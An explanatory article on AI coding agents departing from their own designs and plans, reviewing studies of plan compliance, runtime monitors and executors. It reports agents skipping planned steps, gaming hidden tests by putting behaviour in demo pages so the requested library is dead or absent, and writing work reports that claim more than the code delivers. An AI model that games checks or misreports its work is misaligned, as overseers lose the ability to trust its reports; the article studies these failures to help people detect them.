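# How AI coding agents depart from their own designs, and how to check that they followed them

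## What it means for an implementation to drift from its design

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task done. Many developers now ask an agent to write a design first and then build from it. Sometimes the finished code departs from the design without anyone having decided that it should, which software engineers call drift. Drift is easy to miss because the program may still run well and pass every test, and the agent may report in its closing summary that it completed the whole design.

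### From a request to a finished program

The model inside a coding agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a stopping rule. When the model writes a tool call, for instance to open a file or run the tests, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for the Codex agent. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", instead of making another tool call. That message signals that the work is over. Nothing in the cycle, as OpenAI describes it, requires anyone to open architecture.md before the model sends the message. The full log of actions, tool results and messages is the agent's trajectory.

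A larger task produces a chain of documents. A specification states the behavior or properties that the finished software must have. A design states what the agent will build and how the parts fit together, and a plan lists the steps in order. The code and its tests follow, and then a work report, in which the agent states what it did and what now works. The agent writes each of these from the ones before it, and it can leave something out each time.

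Specifications and designs often overlap in practice. A specification that names modules and libraries, for example, also serves as a design. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that 77.6% of the specification files in a sample of popular public repositories also contain implementation detail, which most makers of specification tools want in a separate design file.

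### Four failures

People who complain that an agent "didn't do what it said" may mean any of these:

1. The design does not match what the user wanted.
2. The agent does not follow the steps of its plan.
3. The code does not match the design.
4. The work report does not match the code.

An agent can depart from its own design by not following its plan, by writing code that doesn't match the design, or both. It can skip a planned step and still produce code that fits the design, or complete every step and produce code that doesn't fit because the plan left something out. A mistaken design and a false report matter mostly because each can hide a departure or look like one.

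Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, put the difference between a mistaken design and mistaken code into logic, in a notation they take from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson. Let R be what the user requires, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment where the software will run, and P the program. A correct development needs two things:

- S ∧ W ⊨ R: whatever meets the specification, in the assumed environment, also meets the requirement.
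- P ⊨ S: the program meets the specification.

They call the distance between R and S the requirement gap, and the distance between S and P the conformance gap. Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. If S is wrong, a program that nobody wanted will pass even a perfect check. The same argument applies when S is a design instead of a specification. Neither formula covers the plan or the work report, so those need separate comparisons.

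### An invented example

Here is an invented case. A neighborhood tool library asks a coding agent for a small lending website. The organizer writes that nobody should have more than three tools out at once. The agent writes a design with five commitments:

1. All database access goes through one module, called `store`.
2. A member may hold at most three open loans.
3. The system stores late fees in whole cents.
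4. Every loan and every return adds a line to an audit log.
5. Reminder emails go onto a queue, and a separate process sends them.

It also writes a six-step plan. One step is to compare the finished code with the design. No step mentions the audit log.

The agent then builds the site. It keeps the loan limit, the whole cents and the email queue, but it omits the audit log and replaces the `store` module with database queries written directly into the code for each page. It skips the comparison step, then writes and runs 24 tests, all of which pass. It reports that all five design decisions are in place and that 24 tests pass.

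This example contains all four failures. First, the design is based on a misreading of the organizer's request, and the code follows it. One loan can cover several tools, so a member with three loans could have nine drills at home. Second, the agent skipped a planned step. Third, the code breaks two commitments. Fourth, the report is false about the design, though it is accurate about the tests.

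The tests pass because they check only the pages the site returns, and a page that queries the database directly shows the same tools as one that goes through `store`. A test for the audit log would have been easy to write, but the agent didn't write one. The `store` commitment, however, is about structure and has almost no visible effect on what the site does, so a check has to look at the code, for instance by listing which files import the database library. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) studies the instruction files that developers leave in a project for coding agents, and its sample excerpt includes a rule that only one folder may import the database library.

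| Check | Design against the user's wish | Steps against the plan | Code against the design | Report against the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Misses it: a test enforces the three-loan limit | Misses it | Misses both departures | Confirms only that the tests pass |
| Read the work report | Misses it | Misses it: the agent did not mention the skipped step | Misses both departures | Misses it |
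| Compare the code with the design | Misses it: the code has the limit that the design states | Misses it | Finds both departures | Exposes the claim about five decisions |
| Read the trajectory | Misses it, unless the reader also knows the request | Finds the skipped step | May show the direct queries | May expose the claim |
| Show the design to the organizer | Finds it, if the organizer reads closely | Misses it | Misses both departures | Misses it |

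Reading the agent's report is the weakest check in the table. If the agent had written that it left out the audit log, the organizer would have known within seconds, but a reader can't tell an honest report from a false one without checking something else. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a paper on software that blocks code changes when they disagree with the specification, starts from the same point: "An agent that says *done* proves nothing". In that paper, a recorded test and a list of what changed make the agent's claim checkable.

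### Bugs, drift and recorded changes

Code can drift from its design without having a bug, because drift is a departure from a stated decision and a bug is wrong behavior. The direct database queries in the tool library are drift but not a bug. The site works, but anyone who later wants to change the database has to search through every page. A late fee that comes out one day too high is a bug, and it may occur in code that follows all five commitments.

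Some faults are both drift and ordinary bugs. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), based on more than 15 applications that the lab built with five coding agents and similar tools, gives the example of a shop that takes 10% off the whole cart when an order exceeds $40. The agent might instead discount each item that costs more than $40. If the design states the cart rule, that code has drifted from the design and also charges the wrong price. The lab also found that agents repeatedly suppress errors to keep an application running. In one example, a request fails and the user sees a "Generating…" message that never goes away, while the error appears in a developer console. That is an ordinary bug, but it can look like an implemented feature to someone who sees only the interface.

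Changing a design can also be the right thing to do. Suppose the agent had found that the `store` module made the search page too slow, told the organizer, and rewritten the first commitment and recorded why. The code would be the same as in the case of drift, so nobody can tell drift from a recorded change by looking at the code alone.

Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, describes how unrecorded drift builds up. An agent changes the code, nobody updates the specification, the tests still pass, and the next agent works from a specification that is no longer true. Grabowski proposes that the agent update the specification in the same commit as the code, and that a human approve any change to what one part of the system guarantees to the others. A placeholder for unfinished work is allowed only as an open exception that names the later work that will replace it. Human approval seems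 essential, because an agent free to change the design could hide any departure by rewriting the commitment afterwards.

It can be hard to tell whether the code or the specification is wrong, even when comparing them side by side. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets sessions to expire after 30 minutes, while the code uses 60. If the agent was told 30 and wrote 60, they call it implementation drift. If a later decision made 60 correct and nobody updated the specification, they call it spec decay. They note that automated checks can show that the two disagree, but not which is wrong.

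Code can also violate a design rule from the day the rule is written. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 written rules about which parts of a project may import which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them when they were written, usually in older code. Such rules describe the architecture a team wants. Counting an agent's departures therefore requires knowing what the code looked like before the agent changed it.

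### Where the idea comes from

The classic description of the problem is *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992). Perry and Wolf divide a software product into requirements, architecture, design and implementation, and name two architectural causes of systems becoming brittle as they age. The first is erosion, which comes from violations of the architecture, and which they compare to removing load-bearing walls. The second is drift, which comes from insensitivity to the architecture. Drift leads less to disaster than to a system without a clear form. Such a system is hard to adapt, and because its architecture has become obscure, the next person can violate it much more easily.

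In that vocabulary, the tool library's direct queries are erosion. Later writers didn't keep to the distinction. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) notes that "erosion" often refers to all divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. In *Architectural Degradation*, Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2025) reviewed 108 studies from 1992 to 2024 and found that writers use "erosion", "decay" and "aging" interchangeably. Writing about coding agents, Agarwal and colleagues use "drift" for things that Perry and Wolf would have called erosion, as does Grabowski.

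For anyone checking an agent's work, the more useful part of the 1992 paper may be its account of what counts as a violation. Perry and Wolf want architects to mark which properties are essential and which are decorative, and to constrain only what they need to, leaving the rest to the implementer. In their example, the architecture for a compiler lists an optimizer as preferred but not necessary, so a compiler without one still satisfies the architecture. By the same rule, an agent that picks its own file names hasn't departed from a design that leaves them open, and a missing audit log counts as an omission only because the design called for one. If a design doesn't separate requirements from preferences, the checker has to guess which departures are violations.

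They also hoped that tools would check the architecture against the requirements and the design against the architecture. Later work produced some of these tools, including reflexion models, which compare a high-level model of a system with its source code.

### One author for the design, the code, the tests and the report

In Perry and Wolf's account, an architect sets constraints that other people have to satisfy. A programmer who receives a design must understand it well enough to build from it, and will probably ask questions when it makes no sense. This works as an unplanned check on the design, which is lost when an agent builds from its own design. In the tool library, the agent wrote "three tools" as "three loans" in its design, then repeated the change in the code, in a test that expects the site to refuse a fourth loan, and in a report that counts the limit as done. The four documents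 agree because they all rest on the same reading of one sentence.

Two artifacts made from the same interpretation go wrong on the same inputs, which Sion and April call a common-mode failure. The concern predates language models. Knight and Leveson showed by experiment that even programs written independently by separate teams failed in correlated ways, and the IEEE 1012 standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build software and those who verify it.

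Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured part of the effect. They had five models write solutions to small programming tasks and kept faulty solutions, preferring those with faults that few of the reference tests caught. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation, right after the faulty code, or in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Both kinds of test suite ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so low coverage doesn't explain the difference. Showing a model the task description alongside the code, rather than the code alone, made no statistically significant difference.

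*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model reads a faulty comparison function, mistakes the fault for intended behavior, and writes a test that asserts it. These results are about short functions, and Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small models and placed the faulty code in the conversation themselves. The results show that errors in code carry over into tests. A misread design could plausibly carry over into everything downstream in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

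Sion and April's own study is evidence against the strong form of the worry. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 precise specifications for three small web-style services, five times each. In all 15 runs, the finished program passed hidden tests whose source the agent could not read, so they found no shared misreading. They did find gaps in the builder's tests. When they planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, the builder's own tests detected 85.1% of them, while tests written by the same model in a fresh context detected 95.4%. The builder had often handled a subtle rule correctly without testing it, so a later session could break the rule without any test failing. A verifier from another company did no better than the builder's own tests, but the study tried only one pair of models, so that verifier may simply have been weaker.

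The precise specifications probably explain much of that result. For one service, Sion and April deliberately left five points open, including what "case-insensitive" means for letters outside basic English text. The builder never raised that point, but a fresh verifier that saw the specification but not the code raised it in four runs out of five. When wording is this loose, a builder can end up implementing "three tools" as "three loans".

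People could catch such departures by reading, but most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or passed the review to another agent. Nearly all of the 21 participants relied mainly on agent-written tests, and some insisted that an agent must not review its own implementation. One participant described reading the agent's draft while asking "is that what I want?" Asking that question would have preserved the tool library's loan limit.

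Drift can also mislead readers after the work is finished. Ghimire and Damian cite the computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that knowledge of a program's design is largely in its developers' heads. A coding agent starts each session knowing only what it can read in the project's files. If the tool library's design still lists a `store` module that was never built, the next agent will read about it there and have no colleague to ask.

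## Studies of agent logs: whether agents follow a stated plan

A trajectory lists every step an agent took, so researchers can compare it with a plan without judging the code. Two studies from 2026 do this for thousands of runs. In one, the harness gives every agent the same short plan, while in the other, the agent writes a plan for each task. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its changes pass the benchmark's hidden tests.

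Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, an open-source harness whose opening instructions to the model contain a four-phase plan:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the application code.
4. Validation: run that test again and write others to check the patch.

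The harness doesn't force the model to do any of this. Liu and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small), all small or dated by late-2026 standards. The eight settings were the standard plan, no plan, and six altered versions of the plan.

### Scoring a trajectory

Fixed rules assign each action to a phase. A newly written test counts as reproduction if the agent runs it before its first edit to the application code, and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counts as neither, because the standard plan doesn't include it. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the rules. However, they sampled only the first action of each planned phase, so their agreement is little evidence of the rules' accuracy on actions outside the plan.

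For a plan with *m* phases, the measures are:

- Phase compliance = (planned phases that occur at least once) / *m*
- Order compliance = *L* / *m*, where *L* is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order
- Phase fidelity = *m* / (*m* + *u*), where *u* is the number of different unplanned phases that occur
- Plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

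The last score is the geometric mean of the other three, and it equals 1 only if the agent goes through all the planned phases, in order, and does nothing else. Going back to an earlier phase does not lower the score.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the measures with two faulty trajectories. In one, the agent writes reproduction tests in steps 1 to 4, reads the code in steps 5 to 7, makes its first edit at step 8 and validates at step 10. The plan puts reading the code before writing the tests, so the phases, in planned order, first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence in that list has three of the four numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occur and no others do, so plan compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

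In the other trajectory, the agent reads code for three steps, edits a file and submits. It skips reproduction and validation. Phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5 and fidelity is 1, so plan compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Neither agent resolved its issue.

The three parts are supposed to carry equal weight, but skipping a phase lowers two of them, because a phase that never occurs can't occur in order either. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent carries out each phase, so a single trivial test counts as validation. One unplanned phase lowers fidelity from 1 to 0.8 in a four-phase plan, whether the agent enters it once or fifty times.

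A bigger limitation is that these measures describe the steps an agent took and can't show whether the code has the designed structure. In the invented tool library example from the previous section, the agent had a six-step plan and skipped the step of comparing the code with the design. If it did the other five in order and nothing else, its plan compliance is (5/6 × 5/6 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.89, although the skipped step was the one most likely to expose the missing `store` module. The score would be the same if the agent had built the module, because writing `store` and writing direct database queries are both edits to application code.

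### Four models under the standard plan

| Model | Behavior under the standard plan | Link between compliance and success |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Does all phases in order, and adds others | Positive, p = 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Complies least, in both phases and order | Positive, p = 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Adds almost nothing, but often skips or reorders phases | Positive, not significant (p = 0.60) |
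| GPT-5 mini | Adds phases and usually skips reproduction | Negative, not significant (p = 0.285) |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which lowered their fidelity scores. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice and conclude that the plan is incomplete, so part of the measured non-compliance comes from a fault in the plan.

For two of the four models, compliance was significantly higher on resolved issues than on unresolved ones. The result for GPT-5 mini suggests some caution about even those two. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading to patching on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which agents are also more likely to fail. Difficulty can therefore affect both how an agent works and whether it succeeds, so comparing resolved with unresolved runs can't separate the effect of compliance from the effect of difficulty.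 Changing the plan and observing the results gives better evidence.

### Removing, cutting and extending the plan

Without any plan, all four models resolved fewer issues. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1. The R1 result is a little odd, because R1 complied least when it had the plan. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can focus an agent's reasoning even if the agent doesn't carry it out properly.

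Agents did worse with a plan that left out a phase than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, success fell notably for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. When it left out validation, GPT-5 mini did much worse, while DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway, lost little. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that didn't mention reproduction, so they seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase.

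Adding phases didn't help much either. One version told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did something like this and barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 resolved fewer issues, possibly because long test output early in the run led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug. Asking these three models to summarize their changes before submitting made almost no difference.

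When reproduction was removed from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of 497 issues and eventually stopped. When the plan instead included the harmless-looking summary step, it wrote them in 413. Because these failures were in operating tools, they don't show how R1 responds to a plan, and its collapse under the altered plans is weak evidence that a bad plan is worse than none. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small are stronger evidence.

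Liu and colleagues also found that agents varied significantly across three runs of the standard plan. They repeated the comparisons using only issues that a model had resolved every time or failed every time, which left between 287 and 401 issues per model, and found the same main patterns.

One change to the prompt did help all four models resolve more issues. In this reminder setting, the harness reinserted the standard plan into the conversation every five steps. Plan compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three, so better compliance, as the score measures it, can't fully explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from wandering off, for instance into unrelated directories. Returning to the right directory sooner would help an agent without changing its phases.

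### Why agents skip steps

Liu and colleagues treat their explanations of skipped steps as speculation, but the altered plans allow some of them to be tested. One explanation is that models skip steps out of habit. With no plan in the prompt, each model fell back on a routine, presumably learned in training. Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the problem, patched it and validated the patch. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

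So high compliance may reflect an agent's habits rather than the plan. Devstral-small scored well under the standard plan, but it would have done most of those things anyway. Cases where the plan conflicts with the habit are more informative. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced first. Habit might also help explain a pattern in real commits. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that agents comply with written project instructions 59.8% of the time on average, but tend to follow a given instruction either always or never.

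Another explanation is context pressure. The plan appears at the start of the conversation, followed by a growing pile of file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. The model chooses each action mostly from what it has just read, so the plan may lose influence as the log grows. The benefit from reminders and DeepSeek-V3's trouble with long test output both fit this explanation, but neither result isolates context pressure as the cause. For example, a reminder might also help an agent that never lost track of the plan.

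Memorization is another possibility, since SWE-bench Verified is old enough that models may have seen its issues, or successful trajectories for them, during training. An agent that partly remembers a fix has little reason to reproduce the bug. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the settings on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose makers tried to keep it out of training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching, and often never reached validation.

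That drop is based on only 31 issues. The models failed so many of the 266 Python issues in SWE-bench Pro that Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model could resolve with the standard plan. SWE-bench Pro is also both harder and less familiar, so we can't tell from the drop whether difficulty or unfamiliarity makes agents leave the plan.

### Plans that agents write themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied a generic plan with the same four phases for every issue. An agent that drafts its own design usually writes a longer and more specific plan. It might follow that plan more closely because it chose the steps, or less closely because there are more of them.

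In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had the model declare a plan for each task in one of four modes. A predefined plan is fixed before the work starts. A sequential plan lets the agent revise later steps as results come in. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller tasks, and a search plan lists alternative ways to do the whole task. The agent then received its plan as text and worked in an ordinary loop, one action at a time. A rule-based checker matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, no matter how many other actions came in between.

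On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept its plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. (The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, a range that fits its household and web tasks but not the coding ones.)

These numbers look far worse than the scores in the first study, mostly because the test is stricter. The trajectory that scored 0.91 there after starting out of order would fail here. The test is also harder to apply, because Oota and colleagues had to decide whether a loose series of actions amounted to a specific plan, while Liu and colleagues only had to classify each step by type of action. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 100 trajectories. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The checker's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. All 100 trajectories came from household tasks, so the checker's accuracy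 on code is unknown.

The overall figures must also count some permitted revisions as failures, because a sequential plan explicitly allows the agent to change later steps, but the checker compares the run with the plan as first declared. The results for predefined plans avoid this problem, since those plans are supposed to stay fixed. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 29.6% of its predefined plans and Qwen3.6-35B followed 28.2%. These rates are somewhat better than the overall figures, but each model still departed from about 70% of the plans it had declared to be final.

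Oota and colleagues also found that agents follow longer plans less often. On SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B followed 47.9% of its shortest plans, 22.3% of those with four or five steps, 13.6% of those with six or seven and 5.9% of those with eight to ten. This decline could occur without any loss of memory or attention, because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. If an agent carried out each step in its proper place 72% of the time, regardless of the plan's length, it would follow about 23% of plans with four or five steps, 12% of those with six or seven and 5% of those with eight to ten, which is close to Qwen3.6-35B's results. Whatever the cause, an agent building from a twelve-step plan will probably leave out or misplace at least one step.

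### Executors that enforce a plan

A harness can give the model each step itself instead of relying on the model to follow the plan in its prompt. Oota and colleagues built a separate executor for each of the four modes. In the hierarchical executor, for example, one model call splits the task into subgoals, and the executor then sends the smallest pieces to worker calls in order and combines the results. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved.

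| Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Executor for the declared mode | Best single executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.415 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.179 | 0.223 | 0.313 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success was 0.36 with the plan in the prompt, slightly worse than with no plan, and 0.44 with the best executor, which was the hierarchical one for all three models. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of enforcement, because Oota and colleagues identified the best executor after running all four. When each task ran in the mode that the model had declared for it, success was 0.415. The models' choices of mode did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

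The completion figures don't support the conclusion that agents do better when something makes them carry out their plans. The hierarchical executor planned 13.7 units of work per issue with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and completed 2.0 of them, about 16%, before its budget ran out. The sequential executor completed every step it planned but resolved a smaller share of issues (0.395). However, it could rewrite the remaining steps as it went, which makes completion easier.

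The executors enforce the order in which steps reach the model, but they don't ensure that the model does what each step says. The SWE-bench prompt for the predefined executor calls each step "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tells the model to ignore steps that don't fit the code. Oota and colleagues didn't run their checker on these executors because they consider the order guaranteed by construction.

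The gain might come from dividing the work into smaller pieces or from the extra model calls this requires. To partly check the second possibility, Oota and colleagues ran the plain loop without a plan three times per issue and had a model pick the best attempt. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.384 to 0.410, so repetition alone can produce part of the improvement. The agents also couldn't run tests on SWE-bench in this study, and testing is the step programmers would most want a plan to guarantee.

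A less intrusive method is to intervene only when the agent breaks a rule. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that does this for SWE-agent. Before each action runs, LivePlan checks the log so far against fixed rules. If the agent is about to patch before it has located the bug, or to submit without a patch or without validating it, the harness blocks the action and adds advice, up to five times in a row. For problems that develop over several steps, such as staying in one phase for seven consecutive steps, the harness lets the action run and then adds advice. The advice is either a stock message or one that a stronger model writes for the specific case.

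On the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan raised success from 21.8% to 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 52.5% to 58.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. With only rules and fixed messages, the gains were 3.2, 5.8 and 1.7 percentage points, so much of the benefit depends on help from a better model.

The monitor's records also suggest that stronger models try to skip phases less often. On SWE-bench Pro it caught DeepSeek-V3 trying to skip a phase in 80.7% of issues, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 43.9% and MiniMax-M2.5, by far the strongest of the three, in 1.9%. The monitor's rules don't count a skipped reproduction, which was the most common omission in the earlier study. Even so, it looks as if better models seldom patch blindly or submit without checking, and the results for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 probably exaggerate how often current agents do. The same can't be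 assumed for detailed plans, where there is no comparable trend. A model that reliably validates its patch could still leave out an audit log that its plan required.

### When leaving the plan is the better choice

An agent often writes its plan before it has read much of the code, and some of the plan's steps will turn out to be mistaken. An agent that discovers a mistake should arguably change course, as a programmer would. Liu and colleagues take this view and want developers to use plan compliance as a warning signal rather than something to maximize. They say that agents replace a poor ordering of steps with one that works better.

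Liu and colleagues' evidence that agents override bad plans is weaker than it sounds. The main evidence is that Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching when the plan said to patch first. But Devstral-small also reproduces first when it has no plan, so it may have kept its usual order without comparing the two. Its success rate fell moderately under the reordered plan anyway. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order and resolved 196 issues, up from 191, but the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only issues with stable outcomes. The experiments with missing phases are evidence against overriding. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small needed reproduction, so if they could recognize and override a bad plan, they should have kept reproducing bugs when the plan left that phase out. Instead, they did less reproduction and resolved fewer issues.

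The better evidence concerns reproduction tests, which are supposed to fail because of the bug. They are hard to write, and an agent that writes an incorrect one can spend the rest of the run trying to pass it. Liu and colleagues found issues that models resolved only when they had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. In the issues they inspected, the model following the standard plan had written an incorrect test, then repeatedly patched the code and failed the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug.

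These cases are real but uncommon. Liu and colleagues excluded issues whose outcome varied between runs, which left 4, 16, 4 and 7 cases, with the models in the same order. Every model lost more solved issues than it gained when the plan was removed. Liu and colleagues add that a model that fixes a bug without reproducing it may have memorized the fix.

Following a plan written by another model can also make an agent fail if the plan is wrong. The LivePlan paper compares its monitor with SAGE, a method in which a stronger model reads a finished trajectory and writes a new plan for a second attempt. In one case, the new plan told the agent to change a class in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and produced no patch, although it had resolved the issue by itself on the first attempt. With DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Pro, SAGE turned 26 resolved issues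 into failures, while LivePlan, which suggests only the next step, did this to 2. Some of LivePlan's successful runs scored lower on phase fidelity because its advice called for useful work outside the plan, such as running more of the existing tests.

It is also hard to tell in advance which plans are worth following. Oota and colleagues had a model rate each plan for household tasks from 0 to 3 before it saw the execution, and the ratings had almost no relation to success (the strongest correlation was 0.18).

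Some departures from a plan help, but agents in these studies followed harmful plans about as readily as they ignored useful ones. Giving agents general permission to improvise would probably do more harm than good, at least with models like these. A narrower permission seems reasonable, such as letting an agent move on if it can't produce a trustworthy reproduction test after a few attempts, provided it says so.

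In all of these comparisons, "better" means that more hidden tests passed. An agent can pass them without building the requested design, so a departure that looks harmless or even helpful in these data may have removed something the tests don't cover. The studies also don't report whether agents told anyone about departing from the plan, which matters as much to a person checking the work as whether the departure was wise.

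## Experiments in which the tests pass but the requested design is missing

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) used a controlled experiment to show how an agent can pass hidden tests without building the requested design. The researchers gave two coding agents the same job, with the tests in some runs and without them in others, and then checked which part of the code produced the tested behavior.

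### One data table, built 18 times

The agents had to take a data table written in React and rebuild it in Angular, a competing framework for building web interfaces. The table comes from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts for web applications. People can sort it, select rows, resize columns and move around it with the arrow keys. The original's source code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification, which left little room for misreading. Every run also used the same written instruction, which required the agent to structure its work as a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" and not a demo.

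Both agents were GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial product, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the job three times under each of these conditions:

1. **Tests withheld.** The agent gets no tests and stops when it believes the work is complete.
2. **Tests with a warning.** The agent can run the tests as it works, but the instructions call them "a development aid, not … the goal".
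3. **Tests without the warning.** The instructions drop that phrase and some advice on how to work. They tell the agent to stop when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

Each of the 222 tests checks one visible behavior, such as whether a second click on a column header reverses the row order. The agent sees each test's name and whether it passed, but can't read its source code. The React original passes all 222.

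The table library gives a user nothing to click on until an application imports it and fills the table with rows. The tests therefore run against a small demo application, which the agent also writes. They open the demo's pages in a browser, click and type, and check what appears, but they can't detect which file the behavior comes from. If a demo page contains its own sorting code, the sorting tests pass even if the library can't sort, and a team that later installed the library would not get that code.

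Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each library that must track what the user has done: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. A part is in use if the library contains working code for it and the demo calls that code. It is dead if the library contains the code but the demo has its own copy, and absent if the library has no code for it.

| Agent | Tests | Scores out of 222 | Parts dead or absent (of 4) |
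|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Withheld | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | With a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | Withheld | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | With a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries, missing 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors. With the tests, nearly every score was perfect or one short, but in seven of the 12 runs at least one part of the library was unused or missing. One GPT run scored 221 with no library at all, only a single file of 1,758 lines. Several Claude runs that used all four parts scored 222, so the score doesn't show whether an agent built the library.

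In the GPT run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened the help text once, built a library with all four parts and stopped after about nine minutes. Ma and colleagues infer that running the tests, rather than having access to them, leads agents to neglect the library. Their inference fits the other GPT runs, but this is one short run, and the agent chose not to use the tests.

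The zeros for the runs without tests show only that the libraries contained the code. Those runs produced no demo that the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code. No part could then be counted as dead. Claude's first run is an exception, because it had no code for arrow-key navigation and markup in the researchers' demo made up for it. That part looks absent by the audit's own definition.

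Running the tests also changed how long the agents worked and what they included with the library. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, running them 35 to 114 times. Without the tests, it always included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of its own tests, but it included neither in any of the six runs with them, even when the library itself was sound.

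Agents that were given no tests checked their work mostly with unit tests, which call pieces of code directly and don't click on anything. One Claude run considered testing in a browser, decided that "the unit tests cover the logic", and missed 33 behaviors. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program over several stages, suggests that this kind of confidence is common. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent's own passing tests were almost no evidence that the work was right.

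### Final reports that describe a library

In three of its work reports, the GPT agent claimed more than its code delivers. One report lists "selection/sort/sizing services" among the additions, which exist but aren't imported by any page of the demo. Another lists "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing", but the code is the single file with no library. The third describes a component library as finished, but that library can only draw a table and has no code of its own for selecting, sorting or resizing.

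All three reports also give 222 as the number of passing tests. When Ma and colleagues scored the runs themselves, 222 tests passed in the first run and 221 in the other two, so the reported counts were either correct or off by one.

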